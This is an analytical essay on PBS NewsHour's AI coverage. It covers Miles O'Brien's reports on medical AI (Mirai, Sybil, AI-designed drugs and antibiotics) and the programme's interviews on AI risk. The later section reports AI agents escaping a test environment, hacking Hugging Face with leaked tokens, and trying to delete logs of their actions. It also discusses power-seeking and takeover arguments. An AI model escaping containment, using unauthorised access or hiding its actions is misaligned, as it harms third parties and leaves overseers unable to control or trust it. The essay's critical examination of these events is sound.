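In May 2026, researchers in San Francisco published *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues), a trial in which doctors acted on Mirai's scores. They ran Mirai on 4,145 women at a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients, and it flagged 525 of them, or 13 percent. On certain days, staff offered the flagged women an immediate reading of their mammogram and, if it looked suspicious, further imaging the same day. One hundred women accepted. On the other days, flagged women waited as usual.

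For women who needed further imaging, the median time from mammogram to completed imaging was 1.3 hours with the fast service and about five weeks without it. The median time to biopsy fell from 59 days to 20. Most of the time saved came from the service itself, which would have been just as quick for anyone who received it. Mirai was used to select which women to offer it to, and 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found were in the 13 percent of women it flagged. The trial didn't measure whether earlier diagnosis improved survival. It also used Mirai's estimate of risk over a single year to decide whose mammogram to check first, whereas O'Brien had presented Mirai as a way to predict cancer years ahead.

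AI might also help decide who needs extra scans. American doctors often recommend them to women with dense breasts. AJMC (2026) reported on a study in which choosing exams by breast density selected 41.4 percent of exams and caught 46 percent of the cancers, only slightly better than choosing at random. A deep-learning risk score caught 49.1 percent while selecting 22.7 percent of exams.

It isn't yet clear how many cancers the extra scans would find. UCSF's *Mirai-MRI* trial will count the cancers that MRI detects in women whom the AI rates as high-risk. The trial began in November 2025 and has a target of 400 participants, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Mirai-MRI*. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the scans help the women live longer.

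### Sybil

After a friend of hers developed lung cancer, Barzilay worked with the friend's oncologist, Lecia Sequist, to apply the same approach to CT scans. Their model, Sybil, can forecast lung cancer from one scan, without the patient's smoking or medical history. O'Brien reports that its forecasts are correct 80 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the group of patients.

The original paper, *Sybil* (2023), reports two measures. For cancer within one year, it gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops cancer above one who doesn't. Sybil scored 0.92, 0.86 and 0.94 on three groups of patients. Over six years, its concordance indices for the same groups were 0.75, 0.81 and 0.80. O'Brien's range seems to run from the middle six-year result to the highest one-year result. The range has the same error as his figure for Mirai, and it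 also hides how much harder it is to predict cancer further ahead.

In a later validation, Sybil's AUC also fell, from 0.94 in the first year to 0.79 in the sixth, according to ILCN, a lung cancer news site. The results remained strong after the researchers excluded cancers diagnosed within three months of the scan, many of which were probably already visible on it.

In the film's cancer segment, the radiologist Florian Fintelmann shows O'Brien a scan with no visible sign of disease, in which Sybil had nevertheless predicted a problem. When O'Brien asks what Sybil is seeing, Fintelmann calls this the million-dollar question, then wonders aloud whether it matters.

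Knowing what Sybil bases its predictions on matters when doctors want to use the model on a different kind of patient. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports that Sybil's one-year AUC was only 0.67 in hospital patients who already had lasting spots on their lungs. Many of these patients had received a contrast dye, which was absent from Sybil's training data, but leaving them out raised the AUC only to 0.68. If anyone knew what Sybil relies on in a scan, they might have predicted this failure.

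| Model | Patients | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Seven hospitals in five countries | Concordance index, up to five years | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Mirai | Women in Mexico | Concordance index, up to five years | 0.63 |
| Mirai | Women screened as clear, some of whom developed cancer before their next screening | AUC, one to three years | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| Sybil | Three groups in the original paper | AUC, one year | 0.86 to 0.94 |
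| Sybil | The same three groups | Concordance index, six years | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| Sybil | Hospital patients with lasting lung nodules | AUC, one year | 0.67 |

### Drugs designed with AI

Petrina Kamya, a theoretical chemist at Insilico Medicine, shows O'Brien how her company designs drugs. The software first predicts the shape of a protein involved in a disease, partly with DeepMind's AlphaFold. It then generates molecules that might fit the protein and block it. The chemist sets criteria, a step O'Brien compares to choosing the number of bedrooms on Airbnb, and the computer returns a ranked list after 48 to 72 hours. Kamya says she would have thought of some of the molecules by herself, but not all.

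O'Brien adds that there are no shortcuts for human trials, "nor should we hope for that". Insilico's experience since then supports his point. Its most advanced drug, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients.

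Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the decisive Phase III trial that July. The trial will follow 320 patients for a year and has a quite conventional design, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov said the company can develop a candidate drug from scratch in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

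No drug discovered with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, and the agency should decide on it in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as discovered with AI is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Other candidates have failed, one in Phase 1 and another in Phase 2.

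Some researchers see a higher success rate already. At a conference in July 2026, the oncologist Marina Chiara Garassino said that 80 to 90 percent of AI-designed drugs pass Phase 1, roughly doubling a molecule's odds of reaching the market, according to OncLive's *ILCC 2026 Top 5* (2026). Phase 1 mainly tests safety, though, and most drugs fail later. The tracker gives the FDA's usual pass rates as about 70 percent for Phase 1, 33 percent for Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent for Phase 3. Multiplied together, they give a drug entering trials about a 6 percent chance of passing all three:

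$$0.70 \times 0.33 \times 0.28 \approx 0.06$$

Raising the first number to 0.85 increases the result only to about 0.08. To double the odds from this starting point, AI would also have to produce drugs that work better in patients, and there are too few late-stage results to know whether it does.

### The antibiotics report

Kamya told O'Brien that cheaper discovery would let companies pursue neglected diseases. Antibiotics are a good test of that hope. They are the subject of O'Brien's most recent AI report for the NewsHour, *How AI is helping researchers develop antibiotics to fight drug-resistant infections*, which he made with Caleb Hellerman of the Global Health Reporting Center. It aired on May 27, 2026, according to PBS's listing for the clip, *How AI is helping researchers develop new antibiotics* (2026).

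The report is set in Jim Collins's laboratory at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard. Researchers there used to take compounds from a freezer and test them on bacteria one by one, finding something promising less than 1 percent of the time. Collins's team trained a neural network on molecules whose effect on bacteria they already knew, then used it to evaluate molecules they hadn't tested.

Collins says the network works "bond by bond, substructure by substructure". In networks of this kind, each atom v starts with a list of numbers h that describes it. The program repeatedly updates the list using those of the atoms bonded to it:

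$$h_v^{(t+1)} = f\Big(h_v^{(t)},\; \sum_{u \in N(v)} g\big(h_u^{(t)}, e_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

N(v) is the set of neighbouring atoms, e describes the bond between two atoms, and f and g are functions whose weights the network learns. After one round each atom's list reflects its immediate neighbours, and after several rounds a larger piece of the molecule. The program combines all the lists and estimates the probability that the molecule stops bacteria from growing.

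The team ran the network on a library of about 6,000 compounds, looking for one that was effective, harmless to human cells and unlike known antibiotics. Only one met all three conditions, and they called it halicin. Barzilay was one of the scientists who discovered it. The Genetic Literacy Project's *When superbugs threaten vulnerable children* (2026) dates the discovery to 2020. The name comes from HAL, the computer O'Brien had used as his example of dangerous AI in both the Watson report and the NOVA film, but he doesn't mention the connection.

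Halicin already existed, and other scientists had studied it as a possible diabetes drug. For gonorrhoea, the team went further and designed a new molecule:

1. The AI screened 45 million chemical fragments for signs of activity against the bacterium.
2. The team took the most promising fragment and had the software build about seven million candidate molecules from it.
3. They filtered the candidates and made two of them in the laboratory.
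4. They tested both on real bacteria and on human cells.

Melis Anahtar, a microbiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, shows O'Brien the results on a plate where pink means the bacteria grew and blue means they didn't. One compound worked, and the other was much less effective. The successful compound, which O'Brien doesn't name, is NG1. The team described it in the journal *Cell* in August 2025. It targets a protein that the bacterium needs to build its outer membrane, and it also worked in infected mice.

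The team chose 80 of the seven million candidates to make, but only two proved practical to synthesise. Going straight from seven million to two therefore makes the software seem more selective than it was. Programs can easily generate molecules that chemists can't produce, and this was a bigger obstacle than viewers would have guessed.

The caveats are better than in O'Brien's other reports on useful AI. He says that none of this will speed up human trials, "nor should it", and that it gives drug companies no new reason to make antibiotics, which don't earn much. He never says outright that halicin and the gonorrhoea compound are untested in people, though a careful viewer could work it out. Collins says AI has "changed the game" in the race against resistance, and nobody from outside the project comments on that claim.

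The problem of profit deserved more than a sentence. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discovered Antibiotics* explains that new antibiotics cost as much to develop as other drugs, but patients take them only briefly and doctors hold the best ones in reserve. AI can cut the cost of finding a molecule without changing any of this. MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance. Here's how* suggests that cheaply made molecules could help, but manufacturing is only part of the expense.

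O'Brien also describes the supply of new antibiotics as a pipeline that has dried up. This was out of date for gonorrhoea, because the FDA had approved two new oral treatments in December 2025, gepotidacin and zoliflodacin, both developed through conventional research. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, a non-profit organisation, had run the main trial of zoliflodacin, so there was already an example of how to develop an antibiotic that big drug companies wouldn't pay for.

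## The NewsHour's coverage of the AI risk debate and the reception of O'Brien's work

Journalists other than O'Brien made the NewsHour's main items on whether AI could escape human control. For early 2023, when ChatGPT was new, PBS News' *AI* page lists items by William Brangham, Geoff Bennett and others on subjects from art to health insurance claims. Brangham reported on deepfakes that April, after fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest went viral. The six entries on PBS News' *AI Safety* page are two interviews by Bennett and four Associated Press stories.

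| Date | Length | Journalist | Guest or interviewees | Opposing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 5, 2023 | 8:26 | Geoff Bennett | Geoffrey Hinton | Bennett raised one objection |
| May 16, 2023 | 10:55 | William Brangham | Gary Marcus | No other guest listed |
| August 23, 2024 | 7:17 | Paul Solman | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jerry Kaplan, Reid Hoffman | Both sides interviewed |
| August 31, 2026 | 6:30 | William Brangham | Gary Marcus | None |
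| September 9, 2026 | 7:11 | Geoff Bennett | Amrith Ramkumar | Ramkumar summarised it |
| September 15, 2026 | 9:07 | Geoff Bennett | Senator Mark Warner | No other guest listed |

### Hinton and Marcus in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, had just resigned from Google when he spoke to Bennett in PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023). He said people who work for a company tend to censor themselves. He mentioned fake news, polarisation, job losses and bias, but wanted to talk about the risk that superintelligent AI would take control from people.

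Hinton began by comparing AI with the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large model about one trillion, yet the model can learn far more than any one person knows. He took this as a sign that the model's learning algorithm is better than the brain's. Bennett didn't challenge the comparison, but it is less persuasive than it sounds, because a model is trained on thousands of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime. It stores a great deal in each connection, but it needs far more examples than a person does.

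He asked why AI would want to manipulate people, and whether that would require sentience. Hinton thought that bringing up sentience would only confuse the issue. He explained that someone who wants to get to the airport creates a subgoal, such as finding a taxi. An AI system that can create subgoals would soon notice that getting more control helps with nearly every goal people might give it. O'Brien's NOVA film lacked this explanation, which Hinton had given on the NewsHour almost eleven months earlier.

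The argument shows that power is useful, but not that every system would seek it. Controlling a city would do little to help a program book taxis. The worry grows as systems become more capable and people give them broader goals.

Bennett also put to Hinton the critics' main objection, that talk of a takeover distracts from immediate harms such as fraud and discrimination. Hinton agreed that those harms matter, but he thought countries were more likely to cooperate on preventing a takeover because it threatens all of them, as nuclear war does. He opposed stopping development, mainly because of what AI could do for medicine, and wanted roughly as many resources to go into keeping AI under control as into making it more powerful.

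Eleven days later, Brangham covered a Senate hearing on AI in PBS News Hour's *OpenAI CEO tells lawmakers AI regulation is needed*. His guest was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models who had testified alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At the hearing, Marcus called for a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before companies release AI widely, and Altman proposed licences for the most powerful models. Because both men wanted regulation, a senator or economist who thought it would do harm would have been a more useful second guest than Altman.

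### Solman's report on extinction

Paul Solman, the NewsHour's longtime economics correspondent, made the only taped report of the six, *Experts debate level of threat AI advances pose to humanity* (2024). It opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says that if people keep making AI smarter, it will kill them. He guesses this will happen in his own lifetime and even in that of Solman, who was about 80.

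Yudkowsky expects AI to become smarter than people while remaining poorly controlled, and to kill humanity as a side effect of expanding. He thinks such a system would try to stop depending on electricity that humans generate. He believes the heads of the three leading companies would rather not wipe out humanity but feel they must stay ahead of their competitors.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert at Stanford, answers that people have been imagining murderous robots since *R.U.R.*, the early-1920s Czech play that gave robots their name. He says that machines don't want or need anything ("There's no they there") and that people build them to their own specifications. Kaplan grants that some of these machines could be very dangerous, but he is much more afraid of what people will do with AI than of AI acting by itself.

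This is the central disagreement, and Solman doesn't ask either man to answer the other. Kaplan's point about specifications applies better to a bridge than to a neural network, because engineers specify how to train a network, but the training produces behaviour that nobody specified. His point about wanting isn't decisive either, since a chess program captures its opponent's pieces without having any desires.

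Hinton's taxi example would have helped viewers here. Solman uses a clip from the 2023 interview in which Hinton calls a takeover a threat to everybody, but he leaves out Hinton's reasoning. As a result, Yudkowsky seems to be making a prophecy, and Kaplan seems to have refuted it. In fairness to Kaplan, most chatbots in 2024 answered a question and then stopped, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence for his timing.

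Solman also asks for ratings of the danger from 1, meaning no threat, to 10, meaning extinction. A digital avatar of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, says three or four. Hoffman himself says two. A robot connected to ChatGPT says three, which Solman treats as a 30 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity. But the scale starts at 1, so even if it measures probability, a score s would correspond to

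$$p = \frac{s-1}{9}$$

The robot's three would then mean 22 percent and Hoffman's two 11 percent. If the scale measures how bad the threat is, the ratings can't be converted to percentages. Solman's best reply is that he would leave a room if there were a one in ten chance it held a bomb, which is a good answer to Hoffman's two.

The avatar and the robot add no evidence. Hoffman says his avatar tries to approximate what educated, reasonable people would want to hear, and ChatGPT does much the same. The NewsHour would have done better to spend the time on a second exchange between Yudkowsky and Kaplan.

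Hoffman makes the most interesting argument on the reassuring side. Humanity already faces pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, and AI might help to prevent some of them. It could therefore add a new risk and still make extinction less likely overall. Suppose AI itself brings a probability a of extinction, everything else brings a probability b, and AI would remove a fraction r of b. When these probabilities are small, the total falls only if

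$$a < r\,b$$

Hoffman gives no values for r or b. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century was 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. On those figures, AI would add more risk than it could remove even if it eliminated the other three. If a were much smaller, Hoffman would be right. His argument depends on the number that he and Yudkowsky disagree about, so it can't settle their dispute.

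Solman identifies Hoffman only by his connection to LinkedIn. Hoffman had also co-founded Inflection with Mustafa Suleyman and sat on Microsoft's board, so he had as much commercial interest in AI as anyone in O'Brien's film. In a clip, Altman compares AI to a hammer, which people can use to build or to kill.

Nobody in the report proposes a remedy. Yudkowsky had called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for an international ban on large training runs, but the report doesn't mention it. Solman ends by hoping, for everyone's sake, that Hoffman is right.

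### The interviews of 2026

By August 2026 the NewsHour had an actual incident to discuss, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Brangham explains in *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (PBS News Hour, 2026) that hundreds of agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment, worked together to hack Hugging Face, and in some cases tried to delete records of their actions.

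Marcus, his guest again, mostly blamed OpenAI. He read a message in which an agent reported attacking Hugging Face with leaked tokens (digital keys), which the agent called "arguably unauthorized". He said that OpenAI should have had a system watching for statements like that, and that cybersecurity companies were laughing at its failure to take such basic precautions.

Marcus also said that these systems don't really understand an instruction such as not to steal credentials. That is hard to reconcile with the message he had just read, in which the agent described its action correctly and went ahead anyway. He could reply that producing the right words isn't understanding. Even so, the distinction matters for safety, because clearer rules might help a system that can't recognise a forbidden action but won't help much with one that labels the action forbidden and still carries it out. Brangham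 didn't pursue this, and nobody from OpenAI appeared.

Marcus proposed industry standards that change as the technology does, as in finance, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

On September 9, Bennett opened the programme with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic a few months before. Coxon had written in a post that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had drawn more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

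Bennett's guest was Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon. Ramkumar said that Coxon and others fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train themselves and quickly become more powerful. In some scenarios, the systems learn to reject human commands. Ramkumar added that one of Anthropic's top scientists had publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

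Ramkumar also summarised the opposing view of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that companies like Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise money and shape regulation in their own favour. Ramkumar replied that Coxon had left and so had nothing obvious to gain. This addresses the accusation of self-interest, but Coxon could be sincere and still be wrong. Nobody asked how the scientist had arrived at 10 percent. O'Brien's complaint that journalists never question such warnings fits this interview fairly well.

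Coxon wanted the leading economies, including China, to coordinate a slowdown. Ramkumar called this a long shot. Bennett added that regulating too aggressively could stifle innovation and competition, and raised the concern about China.

Amna Nawaz covered the argument over a slowdown on September 14. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) presents Trump's rejection of greater oversight as a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted the leading companies to slow down. The next day Bennett interviewed Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. According to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner mainly argued that the United States could make AI safer without losing its race with China.

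Warner's proposed remedy was legislation, and he had announced a package of AI bills in July (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate by October 1, about two weeks after the interview.

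Two days after speaking to Warner, Bennett interviewed Coxon himself for just over ten minutes, according to PBS News. On September 29, after technology executives met Trump, he interviewed Marcus for PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). None of the guests in these six interviews, from August 31 to September 29, represented an AI company or the Trump administration.

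### Comparison with O'Brien's work

In O'Brien's work, the danger usually comes from people who misuse AI, such as a forger with a cloned voice. Loss of control comes up for a few minutes in the NOVA film, mostly through Yoshua Bengio's warning, and in a Terminator clip in the wildfire report. The interviews focus more on loss of control than on misuse. Hinton gave one short answer about fake news, polarisation and jobs before turning to an AI takeover, and the 2026 interviews were largely about systems that people had failed to restrain.

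O'Brien's experts have the advantage of showing what they mean. When Hany Farid copied O'Brien's voice, viewers could judge the result. Hinton could offer only an argument, and Coxon's case rested heavily on where he had worked. The studio interviews also depended too much on Marcus, who is unusual in both thinking AI is much less intelligent than its makers suggest and wanting strict regulation. Viewers heard far less from people who think AI is very capable and the companies can manage it.

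The interviews cover remedies much better. The 2019 deepfake report proposed that platforms run detection software and delete the deepfakes it finds, but the NOVA film, which covers far more serious dangers, recommends little more than discussion. Hinton, Marcus, Coxon and Warner all wanted more definite measures, though their proposals got little scrutiny on air.

### Whether the division of work made sense

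There is a good case for covering the risk debate through studio interviews. Bennett could discuss Coxon's resignation the day after it happened, while a taped report takes much longer to film and edit. An interview also lets a guest develop an argument. Viewers heard Hinton's full explanation of subgoals in 2023, but Solman's editing removed it in 2024. A science correspondent is most useful when there is something to film, and a future AI takeover can't be filmed. Many of the remedies are also political, so an anchor who regularly questions senators is well placed to scrutinize them.

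The drawback is that nobody checked the technical claims. An anchor in an eight-minute interview can't be expected to know whether a trillion connections show that a machine learns better than a brain. The division also separates the benefits of AI from its dangers, although they often come from the same abilities. A regular viewer of O'Brien's reports would learn how a network finds an antibiotic but not why a network might be hard to control, while somebody who watched only the interviews would hear the warnings with little explanation of the technology.

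On balance, the division made sense in 2023, when the debate about loss of control was mainly about the future, but much less sense after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in was a technical failure with logs, a faulty enclosure and a sequence of events to reconstruct, rather like an air accident. O'Brien already covered aviation for the NewsHour and knew how neural networks learn, so he was well suited to report on it.

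### Reception

Salon's and Hautzinger's articles about the NOVA film drew on O'Brien's press appearance and an interview with him. They are useful for learning what he and his interviewees thought, but they don't show how many people watched the film or how independent critics judged it.

Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation, helped found the MIT clinic where Regina Barzilay leads work on AI. On the day of the film's premiere, it published a promotional piece, *MIT Jameel Clinic faculty co-lead Regina Barzilay features on the PBS Nova* (2024), with the film's cancer segment and a transcript. The transcript repeats O'Brien's mistake about Mirai's accuracy without a correction.

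PBS has used the risk debate in teaching material. PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026) asks students to discuss why many experts want independent reviews of AI companies. It came out three days after Bennett's second September interview about regulation, with Marcus, and seems to be based on that interview rather than on anything by O'Brien.
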